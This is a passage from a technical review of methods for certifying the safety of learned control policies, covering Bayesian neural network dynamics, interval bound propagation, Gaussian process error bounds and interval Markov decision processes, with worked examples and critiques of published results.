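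First, drop all noise outside the fixed range. V is never negative, so the integral can only get smaller. Next, replace V inside the range by its minimum there. The noise falls in the range with probability ηⁿ, which gives

V(x, k) ≥ ηⁿ · ∫ min over γ of V(f(x, π(x, k); w) + γ, k+1) · p(w | D) dw

Finally, we split the integral over the weights into bands. For every w in band j, all the possible next states lie in cells with L(·, k+1) ≥ v(j−1), and by assumption the true value in those cells is at least as high. The minimum is therefore at least v(j−1), and summing over the bands gives the lower bound L(q, k). Since the definition of the bands covers every state in the cell, this bound holds for every x in q.

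If a weight vector counted in two bands, the sum would include its probability twice and could be too large. Leaving out weight vectors only lowers the sum. Nobody can find all the weights that belong to a band, but the method needs only some that provably do. It finds them by testing small boxes of weights around samples from the posterior.

### The two-level algorithm

In their Algorithm 1, Wicker and colleagues present the method with a single threshold v between 0 and 1. For each step, starting from the last, and for each cell q outside the goal, the algorithm does the following:

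1. Set v to the highest certified value at the next step among the cells near q.
2. Draw weight vectors from the posterior and put a small box around each.
3. For each box of weights, compute a box in the state space that contains every possible next state from q, with every noise value in the range.
4. Keep the box of weights if every cell that the state box touches has a value of at least v.
5. Remove any overlaps between the boxes kept, add up their posterior probability, and multiply the total by v and by ηⁿ.

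If the policy is a table with one action per cell, step 3 uses that action. A neural network policy may choose different actions within a cell, so the algorithm first has to enclose all of them in a box of actions.

In the example above, a threshold of 0.9 gives 0.9801 × 0.9 × 0.80, or about 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the version with more levels, because the 15 per cent of weights that guarantee only 0.5 contribute nothing. A threshold of 0.5 would include them but count all the weights at only 0.5, which gives about 0.47.

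Any threshold gives a valid bound, and Wicker and colleagues report that choosing the highest value nearby works well in practice. But this choice can make the bound much lower than necessary. Suppose the cells near q all have values between 0.93 and 0.95, so the threshold is 0.95. A weight vector whose next states touch a cell with value 0.93 fails the test and contributes nothing to the bound, although it guarantees a success probability of at least 0.93. If every weight vector fails this way, the certified probability of q is 0, even though success is very likely from every nearby cell.

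### What it costs to cut off the noise

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so there is always some tiny probability that the next push sends the puck into the obstacle. Without a limit on the noise, no weight vector could guarantee that the puck avoids it. Wicker and colleagues limit each component of the noise to a range that contains it with probability η = 0.99, about 2.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The bound treats everything outside this range as a failure, even though most of those pushes would not cause one.

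The puck has four state variables, so each step multiplies the bound by 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. A state at least ten steps from the goal therefore cannot have a certified probability above 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. For 25 steps the ceiling is 0.37, and for 50 steps it is 0.13. This ceiling would apply even if the learner knew the dynamics perfectly and the policy never failed. It depends on the number of steps to the goal, so a longer horizon alone does not lower it.

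A larger η raises the ceiling on the bound. With η = 0.9999, ten steps lower that ceiling by less than half a per cent. But the range of noise then extends to 3.9 standard deviations, 50 per cent farther than before, so the possible next states from a cell spread over more cells, some of which may have low values. This hardly matters if the noise is small compared with the cells, and the larger η is then clearly better. If the noise is large, the wider range may lower the bound more than the larger factor raises it.

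Some of the published averages are hard to reconcile with this ceiling. For a policy optimised for the bound, Wicker and colleagues report an average certified probability of 0.789 over the whole state space, with positive values in 80.8 per cent of states, so the average over those states is about 0.976. But no cell outside the goal can exceed 0.961, so about two fifths of the certified states would have to lie in the goal even if all the others reached the ceiling. Wicker and colleagues don't discuss this. Their printed routine for choosing actions omits the factor ηⁿ when scoring each action. Using those scores in the table would raise the averages, but they don't say whether they did so. For the policy learned without regard to certification, the same calculation gives an average of 0.33 over the certified states, well below the ceiling.

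### Certified and simulated success

The averages over the whole state space mix hard starting states with easy ones. In 2021 Wicker and colleagues made a closer comparison by simulating runs of the BNN model from random starting states near the goal and averaging the certified probability over the cells where these runs started. The simulated success rate and the average certified probability therefore refer to the same model and starting states, and the difference between them measures how loose the bound is.

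Wicker and colleagues tested three systems with neural network policies trained by a standard learning method. The puck had to reach the goal on an open table while keeping its velocity below 1. A simple car, described by its position and wheel angle, had to steer through a zigzag course between five triangular obstacles. A hovercraft had to reach its goal while staying above the ground and below an altitude of 0.5. They computed each simulated figure from 100 runs.

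| System | State variables | Simulated success | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 4 | 0.738 | 0.444 |
| Car | 3 | 1.00 | 0.786 |
| Hovercraft | 5 | 1.00 | 0.668 |

The bounds are informative, but they are 0.21 to 0.33 below the simulated success rates. For the car and the hovercraft, the limit on the noise could account for the whole difference. Over eight steps, it would reduce a success probability of 1 to 0.99²⁴, or 0.786, with three state variables, and to 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.669, with five. Wicker and colleagues do not report how many steps the runs took, so the close match may be a coincidence. Even so, a perfect analysis of the network would leave a large gap over eight steps. The gap would probably be larger for starting states further from the goal, because the losses would build up over more steps.

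When Wicker and colleagues chose the actions to maximise the bound, the gaps for the puck and the hovercraft shrank to about 0.03. Much of the original gap therefore depended on the policy's behaviour, even for the hovercraft, whose learned policy had succeeded in every simulated run.

### Zeros behind the obstacle

In another of the 2021 experiments, an obstacle stands between the puck and the goal. The region directly behind the obstacle has a certified probability of 0, although simulated runs starting there go around the obstacle and reach the goal safely. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the conservatism of the bound, which can result from the recursion.

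The calculation follows a whole cell of states. In the 2023 experiments, a cell was 0.02 wide in each position and 0.08 wide in each velocity. Even with the puck's true equations and no noise, the next positions from one cell spread over 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.08 = 0.048 along each axis. They can touch four cells along each position axis and two along each velocity axis, or 64 cells in all. Noise and uncertain weights spread them further. At every step, the bound takes the lowest value among all these cells, as if an adversary could move the puck to the worst place in its cell after each step.

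A puck going around the obstacle passes close to one of the obstacle's corners. A weight vector contributes nothing to a cell's value if the possible next states under that vector touch the obstacle at all. If this happens for every weight vector, the cell's value is 0. Any cell whose possible next states touch this one under every weight vector then gets 0 as well. A strip of zeros along the side of the obstacle can therefore cut off the whole region behind it from the goal, since every route between them crosses the strip.

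A neural network policy can cause the same problem further back. In the middle of the region, it may steer left from one part of a cell and right from another. The smallest box that contains both actions also contains a push straight towards the obstacle. The policy never chooses this push, but the bound still has to allow for it.

Smaller cells would shrink the region where the certified probability is 0. Wicker and colleagues measure how common these zeros are by reporting coverage, the share of states with a certified probability above 0. A state with a certified probability of 0.01 counts the same as one with 0.99, so they recommend reading coverage together with the average bound.

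### The size of the grid

With m intervals along each of n state variables, the grid has mⁿ cells, and a horizon of N steps requires about N·mⁿ cell evaluations. A grid the size of the puck's policy table, which has 30,625 cells, requires about 1.5 million evaluations for a horizon of 50 steps. In each evaluation, the algorithm bounds the network's output for many boxes of weights, and each bound takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network.

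Certifying a puck policy over 50 steps took Wicker and colleagues about 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, compared with about 10 minutes to train the BNN and the initial policy. The cells within a step are independent, so the work divides easily among processors. But halving the width of the cells in all four variables multiplies their number by 16, which would increase the time from about 6 hours to about four days. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, from 10,000 for four variables to a trillion for twelve if each variable is divided into ten intervals.

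Dividing only some of the state variables keeps the grid small. For two simulated robots with more state variables, a ball and a car, Wicker and colleagues left out variables that did not matter for safety, such as the direction of the car's main sensor. The proof for a whole run then holds only if each cell covers the full range of the omitted variables, because the next state may depend on them.

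For systems with many more variables, the results cover only a single step. The car robot in the 2021 paper has 25 dimensions (23 state variables and two controls), and the certificate bounds the probability that the next action does not move the robot away from the goal. Wicker and colleagues write that the grid needed to certify a whole run would be too large. In 2023 they extended the puck to as many as 48 dimensions in the same way, with an intermediate goal that moves at every step, and still obtained a bound of about 0.5. A bound of 0.5 at each of ten consecutive steps would guarantee only about a 0.001 probability of success over all ten.

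## Bounding a neural network whose weights are uncertain

For each cell, the backward recursion has to check which boxes of weights lead to cells with high certified values. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues showed how to test a whole box of weights at once in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They designed the test for single predictions, such as the label a classifier gives to an image that an attacker may have altered slightly.

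The test encloses every output that the network can produce when the state, the action and the weights each vary within a box.

### Multiplying one interval by another

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In an ordinary network the weights are known, so each product is a fixed number times an interval. In a BNN both factors vary. Let the weight w lie between w⁻ and w⁺ and the input z between z⁻ and z⁺. The product is linear in w for fixed z and linear in z for fixed w, so its extreme values occur at corners:

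lowest product = min(w⁻z⁻, w⁻z⁺, w⁺z⁻, w⁺z⁺)

highest product = max(w⁻z⁻, w⁻z⁺, w⁺z⁻, w⁺z⁺)

Adding the lowest products and the lowest bias gives a lower bound on the sum, and adding the highest ones gives an upper bound. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying them to the two ends of this interval gives the input interval for the next layer. This procedure is called *interval bound propagation*.

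Take a network with one hidden unit that predicts the puck's next velocity along one axis from its velocity v and the force u:

next velocity = w₃ · tanh(w₁·v + w₂·u)

Suppose the cell covers velocities from 0.40 to 0.48, and the policy brakes with a force between −1 and −0.8. The box of weights has w₁ in [0.90, 0.96], w₂ in [0.06, 0.08] and w₃ in [0.95, 1.05]. Then

- w₁·v lies in [0.360, 0.461]
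- w₂·u lies in [−0.080, −0.048]
- their sum lies in [0.280, 0.413]
- the tanh of the sum lies in [0.273, 0.391]
- the next velocity lies in [0.259, 0.410]

The force is negative, so the upper end of w₂·u comes from the smallest weight and the weakest braking. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off at 2.6 standard deviations, widens the final interval to about [0.233, 0.436]. The box of weights passes if every cell that this interval touches has a high enough value.

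In this small example, the interval before noise is exact because each uncertain quantity appears only once. In a larger network, the same velocity v feeds many hidden units, but interval arithmetic treats v as if it could take a different value in each unit. If two units both pass on v and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.08, 0.08]. Such errors grow from layer to layer.

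*Linear bound propagation* avoids some of this error by carrying formulas forward instead of intervals. The product w·z is not linear when both factors vary, but (w − w⁻)(z − z⁻) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives

w·z ≥ w⁻·z + w·z⁻ − w⁻·z⁻

The right-hand side is linear in w and z, and a similar inequality bounds the product from above. Since the formulas still contain the original inputs, terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound. Wicker and colleagues compared the two methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units. The linear method gave slightly higher safety bounds but took about five times as long, for example 723 seconds instead of 136.

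### How much of the posterior a box holds

The algorithm draws boxes around posterior samples and adds up the probability of those that pass. If the posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, weight i having mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, a box from lᵢ to uᵢ in each weight has the probability

product over i of ½ · [ erf((uᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2·σᵢ)) − erf((lᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2·σᵢ)) ]

where erf is the error function, a standard integral of the Gaussian curve. This probability is the *mass* of the box.

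The product shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. An interval of ±2 standard deviations around the mean contains a single weight with probability 0.954, but it contains all of 300 independent weights with probability 0.954³⁰⁰, or about one in a million. The puck's network has six inputs, 50 hidden units and four outputs, which makes 554 weights including biases. For boxes centred on the mean of a Gaussian posterior, the masses are:

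| Margin on each side | 10 weights | 300 weights | 554 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.63 | 0.0000009 | 0.000000000006 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Boxes around posterior samples hold much less of the posterior, because some of a sample's weights always lie far from their means. With 300 weights and a margin of three standard deviations, such a box holds about 0.003 per cent of the posterior on average. A thousand of them would hold about 3 per cent on average, even if none overlapped. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) points out that drawing more boxes cannot solve the problem, since the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights.

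The boxes therefore have to be wide, but wide boxes give loose bounds on the output. In the one-unit example, fixing the weights at the centre of their box gives an interval 0.079 wide for the next velocity. The box of weights above gives a width of 0.151, and a box twice as wide gives 0.223. As the box widens further, the interval eventually touches a cell with a low value, and the whole box then adds nothing to the safety bound. On a simulated car, Wicker and colleagues found in 2021 that a wider margin improved the bound, but they warn that too wide a margin can make it worse.

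The 2020 paper could still report useful bounds for networks with over a million weights because their posteriors were extremely narrow. Batten and colleagues give standard deviations of about 0.00001 for several of these networks, so even varying the weights within a box of ±5 standard deviations hardly changes the output. A posterior this narrow also expresses very little epistemic uncertainty, although representing that uncertainty was the reason for using a BNN.

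Batten and colleagues also found an error in the code for the 2020 paper. The code merged each weight's intervals from all the boxes that passed, then multiplied the probabilities of the merged intervals. Consider two weights with standard Gaussian posteriors and two boxes, one with both weights between 0 and 1 and the other with both between −1 and 0. Each box has probability 0.341², so the correct total is 0.233. The code would merge the intervals into [−1, 1] for each weight and give 0.683², or 0.466, which includes two untested squares. With ten weights, the same mistake would make the result 512 times too large.

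The printed algorithm is correct, but the safety probabilities published in 2020 are overestimates. Batten and colleagues do not say whether the code for the 2021 and 2023 control experiments has the same error. This matters most for the 2021 results because those experiments used Gaussian posteriors.

### When the posterior is a list of samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a finite list of weight vectors, 500 for the puck with one obstacle. Wicker and colleagues' 2023 article describes how to handle such a list as a discrete posterior. Each network on the list has fixed weights, so the algorithm needs no box of weights. It encloses each network's outputs for the cell and its actions, and the mass is the fraction of networks that pass. If 450 of the 500 pass, the mass is 0.9.

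The certificate then applies to a process that picks one of these 500 networks at random at every step. It does not cover the continuous posterior that the samples approximate, because any 500 points have total probability zero under that posterior.

Extending the result to the continuous posterior requires a confidence level. If the samples were independent and all 500 passed for a given cell, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.4 per cent of the posterior passes. But successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are correlated, and the recursion repeats the test for thousands of cells at every step, so a confidence level for the whole certificate would have to account for both the correlation and the repeated tests. The 2020 paper's alternative is to build boxes around the samples, but the masses of those boxes are also Monte Carlo estimates.

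### Depth, width and dimension

To study the effect of depth, Wicker and colleagues trained puck models with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each, using the same cells and number of weight samples for all three. Averaged over half of the state space, the certified probability was 0.811 with one layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. When they drew more weight samples for the three-layer model, its average rose to 0.867, and the certified probability of many states rose from 0 to above 0.6. The running time was 1.5 times as long.

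Part of the apparent effect of depth therefore came from using too few samples. Weights that no tested box covers count as failures, so a small sample can give a low bound even if the enclosures are tight. Wicker and colleagues do not report a one-layer result with the larger sample, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. The experiment also doesn't separate depth from size, since the three models have 136, 292 and 448 weights.

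For the one-step tests in higher dimensions, they generalised the puck to n positions, n velocities and n forces. They tested networks with up to 1,000 hidden units in 12 dimensions. The largest puck had 48 dimensions. If these include the forces, as the description suggests, 32 of them are state variables. Cutting off the noise at η = 0.99 then limits the one-step bound to 0.99³², or 0.72, so the noise could account for more than half of the gap between 1 and the reported bound of about 0.5.

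The BNN for the 25-dimensional simulated car from 2021 has 128 hidden units and about 6,300 weights. Drawing more weight samples raised its one-step bound considerably.

These tests show that the enclosure can handle dozens of inputs and thousands of weights, but not that long-horizon certification scales, because a single step needs no grid over the whole state space. A one-step test also has a simpler target, a single region without gaps. Over a longer horizon, the cells with high enough values may have gaps between them, and an enclosure that touches a gap fails.

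### Tighter bounds

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues proposed another method in 2021. Lagrange multipliers turn the constraints of an optimisation problem into penalties, and this method generalises them by using a function as each multiplier. Batten and colleagues explain that the best possible functions would give an exact result but may be impractical to find, and that simpler functions still give valid bounds. According to Wicker and colleagues, these bounds are tighter than interval and linear ones, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

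This method also needs weights with a limited range, so it cuts off a Gaussian posterior at some number of standard deviations. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) calculate in *BNN-DP* that for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, a cut at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1 per cent of the posterior. They were promoting a rival method, but the product formula supports their figure, since the network has roughly 2,500 weights and 0.9973 to the power of 2,500 is about 0.001.

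BNN-DP bounds the network's average output over the whole Gaussian posterior. It treats the layers like time steps and works backward through them, averaging over the weights of one layer at a time. Averaging makes a large difference because the sum of 100 independent weights, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of only 10σ. If each weight may vary by 3σ, the interval rule has to allow the sum to vary by 300σ, as if all the weights could reach their extremes in the same direction at once.

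Adams and colleagues compared the two methods on data from an eight-link robot arm, measuring the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average output. For a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, the gap was 0.044 with BNN-DP and 0.3 with the older method, even though the older method ignored everything beyond three standard deviations. Both methods did much worse on a deeper network with three layers of 256 units, where the gap was 69 with BNN-DP and in the millions with the older method.

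A bound on the average output can't simply replace the mass of safe weights in a certificate. If half the posterior sends the puck into an obstacle on the left and half into one on the right, the average next position may lie safely between them. The recursion needs the average of the certified value at the next state, not the value at the average state. BNN-DP can bound the average of other functions of the output, and the certified value might serve as one of those functions, but Adams and colleagues tested only single predictions.

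Batten and colleagues also used boxes of weights, but enlarged them. Their first algorithm starts with a small box around a sample, enlarges it until it fails the test, and keeps the last box that passed. Their second uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that should not reduce the safety margin. Given the same samples and starting boxes, both algorithms provably do at least as well as the 2020 method. For the experiments, they corrected the error in the 2020 code, tuned the 2020 method's box size, and allowed every method the same number of tests.

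For a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units, the average bound rose from 26 per cent with fixed boxes to 57 per cent with growing boxes and 58 per cent with the gradient. With two layers of 1,024 units, all three methods gave 0. These methods bound the same mass that the recursion needs, so growing boxes could in principle improve control certificates too, but Batten and colleagues tested them only on image classifiers.

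A low upper bound would show that a policy is bad under the model, not just hard to certify. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) added upper bounds to the 2020 method for single predictions.

Wicker and colleagues' 2021 and 2023 certificates for repeated predictions with BNN dynamics use the original fixed-size boxes. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues also used sets of safe weights over time in 2021, but for a different problem, in which the policy is the BNN and the dynamics are known and noise-free. They restrict the posterior to safe weights, which allows guarantees over an unlimited horizon.

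Two more recent methods apply to networks with fixed weights. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of each neuron from random inputs, which gives tighter linear bounds. These bounds hold with high confidence for at least a chosen fraction of the input region. A cell's certificate must cover every state in the cell, so using these bounds in the recursion would replace a proof with a statistical guarantee that may fail at some unidentified states.

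Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, do handle repeated predictions, on systems with up to 72 dimensions. They carry forward a set of possible states whose description grows only with the square of the number of state variables. This avoids the grid, but it allows only for bounded uncertainty, such as an error in the initial state. The resulting set contains every trajectory of one particular network, but the method doesn't give the probability that this network is the right one.

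## Finite models with intervals of transition probability

A certificate computed from a BNN posterior averages over plausible models, but one can also seek a guarantee that holds for every model in a plausible set. The grid of cells then becomes an *interval Markov decision process* (IMDP), a finite decision model in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit.

The states of the IMDP are the cells of the grid, plus one extra state for everything outside it, which counts as failure. For each cell q, action a and next cell q′, the model stores two limits:

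lo(q, a, q′) ≤ Pr(next state in q′ | current state x, action a) ≤ up(q, a, q′)

Both limits have to hold for every x in q. Noise makes the outcome of an action random. The probabilities of the possible outcomes also vary within the cell, since a puck at the left edge will probably end up further left than one at the right edge, and they depend on the true dynamics, which are known only approximately. If the limits account for all of this, a worst-case calculation on the IMDP gives a valid lower bound for the continuous system, whether the unknown part of the dynamics stays fixed or changes at every step.

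*Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) compares an ordinary MDP with an IMDP for a drone with six state variables flying in turbulence. The MDP used observed frequencies as its transition probabilities, while the IMDP used intervals around those estimates. In 10,000 simulated flights, the policy from the ordinary MDP succeeded much less often than that model predicted, but the IMDP's lower bound held for every sample size tried. The MDP's prediction was probably too high because optimisation favours actions whose success was overestimated by chance.

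### The Gaussian process error bound

For a GP model, the limits come from a bound on the error of the posterior mean:

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β · s(z) for all inputs z, with confidence 1 − δ

Here μ and s are the posterior mean and standard deviation. β is usually larger than 2 because the bound has to hold at all inputs simultaneously.

The bound assumes that f belongs to the kernel's function space, called a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, and that its norm in this space is at most a known number B. The space contains all weighted sums of kernel functions, and the limits of such sums. For a sum with weights aᵢ and centres zᵢ, the norm is

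‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ κ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

A function has a large norm if it takes large values or changes quickly. With the usual kernel and λ = 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.25. If it does so over a tenth of a length-scale, its norm is at least 20.

When the measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a standard choice is

β = B + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)), with γ = ½ ln det(I + K/σ²)

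γ measures how much information the observations give about f, and it grows with the amount and spread of the data. So β depends on the norm limit, the confidence level and the data. In the earlier example of a single observation, with λ = 1, σ² = 0.01, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.3. The error is then at most 0.42 at the observed input and at most 3.4 one length-scale away. The second bound is useless because a function with norm at most 1 never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

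Polymenakos and colleagues assumed that the true dynamics are a sample from the GP. The error bound instead applies to a fixed function f, and its confidence level is a probability over the noise in the data. For the usual kernel, the two assumptions are incompatible, because a function drawn from the GP has an infinite norm with probability 1. The user also has to supply B, which cannot be determined from a finite data set.

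### From the error bound to intervals

In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti, Frew and Lahijanian (2020) turn this bound into transition intervals. For each cell, they put a box around the mean predictions from all its points and widen the box by the largest error in the cell. If the error bound holds, the widened box contains f(x) for every x in the cell.

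In this setting only the measurements are noisy, so the next state is f(x). If the widened box lies entirely inside one cell, the probability of moving to that cell is in [1 − δ, 1]. The interval is [0, δ] for a cell that the box misses and [0, 1] for one that it partly overlaps. These intervals include the risk that the error bound fails, so with δ = 0.01 the lower bounds of 0.99 multiply to about 0.61 over 50 steps. To count the risk only once, one can leave δ out of the intervals and state that the whole IMDP is correct with confidence 0.99.

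If random noise also pushes the system, the limits come from placing the noise distribution at every point of the widened box:

lo = min over y in the box of Pr(y + noise ∈ q′)

up = max over y in the box of Pr(y + noise ∈ q′)

Suppose a system has one state variable and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The next cell runs from 0 to 1, and the mean predictions from the current cell lie between 0.5 and 0.6. If the model had no error, the transition probability would lie in [0.89, 0.90], a range due only to the different starting points in the current cell. With a model error of up to 0.1, the mean could lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.7], and the probability interval widens to [0.83, 0.90]. With an error of up to 0.5, the interval is [0.37, 0.90]. The lower limit therefore falls steeply where scarce data make the error bound large, and a policy that maximises the worst case will tend to avoid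 such regions.

### Robust value iteration

The backward recursion on an IMDP starts as before, with a certified value v of 1 for goal cells and 0 for all other states. Each further step updates every safe cell outside the goal by

v(q) ← max over actions a of min over p of Σ p(q′) · v(q′)

The minimum runs over all probability distributions p that respect the limits for q and a. This calculation is called *robust value iteration*. The algorithm finds the minimum by giving every next cell its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability to cells from lowest value to highest, filling each one up to its upper limit.

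Suppose that an action in some cell has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Stay in the cell | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. The worst case first uses 0.15 of this to raise the unsafe outcome to its upper limit, because a puck that stays may still succeed later. The other 0.10 goes to staying. With one step left, the certified value is 0.6. With two it is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and with more steps it approaches 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75. In the best case, the value approaches 0.8/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.94. The difference between 0.75 and 0.94 comes only from the width of the intervals.

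Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 improves the bound. A cruder method might multiply each next value by the lower limit of its probability and ignore the 0.25 of probability left over. The certified value would then approach only 0.6/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.67.

The policy can also take a second, more cautious action, with transition probabilities in [0.3, 0.5] for the goal, [0, 0.05] for the unsafe region and [0.5, 0.7] for staying. In the worst case, these probabilities are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. The table shows the value of taking each action now and then the better action at every later step.

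| Steps left | First action | Cautious action | Certified value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.690 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| 4 | 0.754 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| No limit | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

A single calculation yields both the best policy and its certificate. The policy is cautious while at least three steps remain and takes the riskier action in the last two. With three steps left, its certified value is 0.768, compared with 0.744 for always taking the riskier action and 0.622 for always being cautious.

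### A drone of unknown mass

The plausible set need not come from a GP. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) consider linear systems whose parameters lie in known ranges, such as a drone with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They assign no probabilities to the values within a range, because the user may have no basis for choosing them. The noise can have any distribution with a density, and the method needs only samples of the noise.

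An action in their IMDP is a target region rather than a fixed control input. The action is available in a cell only if, in the absence of noise, some allowed input would bring a drone of nominal mass into the target region from every point in the cell, though the input may differ between points. During operation, the controller uses the exact state to compute the input that would bring the nominal drone closest to the centre of the target. This removes much of the variation within the cell.

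The actual drone misses the target because of noise and a mass that differs from the nominal value. For each noise sample, Badings and colleagues compute a box that contains the next state for every allowed mass and every starting point in the cell. To get the limits on the probability of moving to a next cell, they count the boxes that lie entirely inside that cell and those that at least touch it.

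For example, suppose that 15,000 of 20,000 boxes lie inside a next cell and 17,000 touch it. The fractions are 0.75 and 0.85, but the limits also have to allow for the random choice of samples. For the upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality adds

√( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

where N is the number of samples and δ is the accepted risk that this one limit is wrong. A model with 480 cells and 480 actions has up to 230,400 different intervals. For all of them to be correct with confidence 0.95, δ has to be about one in ten million. The margin is still only 0.02, because it depends on the logarithm of δ. A similar calculation for the lower limit gives an interval of about [0.73, 0.87]. More samples would shrink the margins, but the gap between 0.75 and 0.85 would remain, since it comes from the unknown mass and the size of the cells.

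In the main experiment, the drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings and colleagues set the noise close to zero to isolate the effect of the unknown mass. They compared their controllers with ones computed only for the nominal mass of 1 kg, and called a controller unsafe at a starting state if its simulated success rate was below its certified probability. Their own controllers were safe for all starting states, even when the mass was well outside the assumed range. At the limits of the range, 6 per cent of the controllers that ignored epistemic uncertainty were unsafe. In simulations with a mass of 0.75 kg, such a controller left the safe region because a lighter drone responds more strongly to the same force. An experiment in which a spring coefficient was also uncertain gave similar results.

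Two further benchmarks test larger models. One is a building with five rooms, whose temperatures must stay within 2.5 degrees of 21 °C for 15 steps of 20 minutes. Each radiator's power is uncertain, by 10 per cent according to the main text and 20 per cent according to the appendix. The model has ten state variables, a temperature for each room and each radiator, which is far too many for a grid. Badings and colleagues therefore treat the heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance of limited size, so that each room becomes a separate problem with two variables. Without this step, even two rooms on the coarsest grid exceeded the computer's 64 GB of memory.

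With it, the running time for one room ranged from 6 seconds for 375 cells to 8 minutes for 7,000 cells. Finer grids gave higher certified probabilities. On the finest grid, accounting for the uncertain radiator power increased the number of transitions from 52 million to 82 million and the running time from 5 to 8 minutes.

The other benchmark is the automatic delivery of an anaesthetic, where three uncertain parameters describe the patient's metabolism. A grid of 8,000 cells was enough to certify controllers for most initial concentrations. The certified probability was low only when one of the three modelled parts of the body started with a high concentration of the drug.

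### Noisy transitions and a Lipschitz constant

Badings and colleagues assume that the form of the equations is known. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires only observed transitions (state, action, next state) and an upper bound on the system's *Lipschitz constant* L. If two runs start a distance d apart and experience the same action and noise, their next states are at most L·d apart.

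One observed transition therefore provides information about the whole cell. The noise is unknown, but under the same noise, every other starting point in the cell would have led to a state within a known distance of the observed one, so each observation gives a box of possible next states. As with the drone, the method counts the boxes inside each next cell and those that touch it, then uses a standard confidence interval for proportions to turn the counts into limits on the transition probability.

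Nazeri and colleagues tested this on a car parking in a maze-like area. They used 200 million random transitions and a 12 × 12 grid. The resulting IMDP had 827 actions and 8,199 transitions, and took about 72 minutes to build. Finding the best policy then took less than a second. They allowed each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000, so the whole model is correct with confidence of at least 0.95.

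The method gave no useful guarantee until each cell was divided into smaller parts to calculate the limits. This is mostly due to geometry. The car's next position shifts one for one with its current position, so L is 1. Without this division, the box around an observed next state must extend at least half a cell in every direction, which makes it at least as wide as a cell. It cannot lie strictly inside any next cell, so the lower limits are all zero. With 3 × 3 parts per cell, the boxes are between one third and two thirds of a cell wide, and many of them fit inside a next cell.

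The smaller parts are also why so much data is needed. There are 1,296 of them and 121 possible control inputs, which leaves only about 1,300 transitions for each combination. A car with only two state variables requires this much data, and Nazeri and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation is computationally expensive.

### Distributions that cannot occur

Even when each limit is exact, the limits together can allow combinations of probabilities that no real system could produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows this with a cell that has six possible next cells in a row. The example divides the noise into five equally likely parts. The first part sends every starting point to next cell 1 or 2, the second to 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which sends every starting point to 5 or 6.

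Every lower limit is 0, because no part of the noise always leads to the same cell. The upper limits are 0.2 for the two end cells and 0.4 for the others. These limits allow a worst case in which cells 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and the rest have 0. But cells 5 and 6 must have a combined probability of at least 0.2, because the fifth part of the noise always leads to one of them.

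Allowing the impossible distribution makes the lower bound looser. Suppose the six cells have the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The impossible distribution gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the worst case is limited to the lower-valued cell for each part of the noise, the result is the average of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.40.

Gracia and Lahijanian build their alternative, a *set-valued* MDP, on this second calculation:

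worst case = Σ over noise parts c of Pr(c) · (lowest value among the cells that c can lead to)

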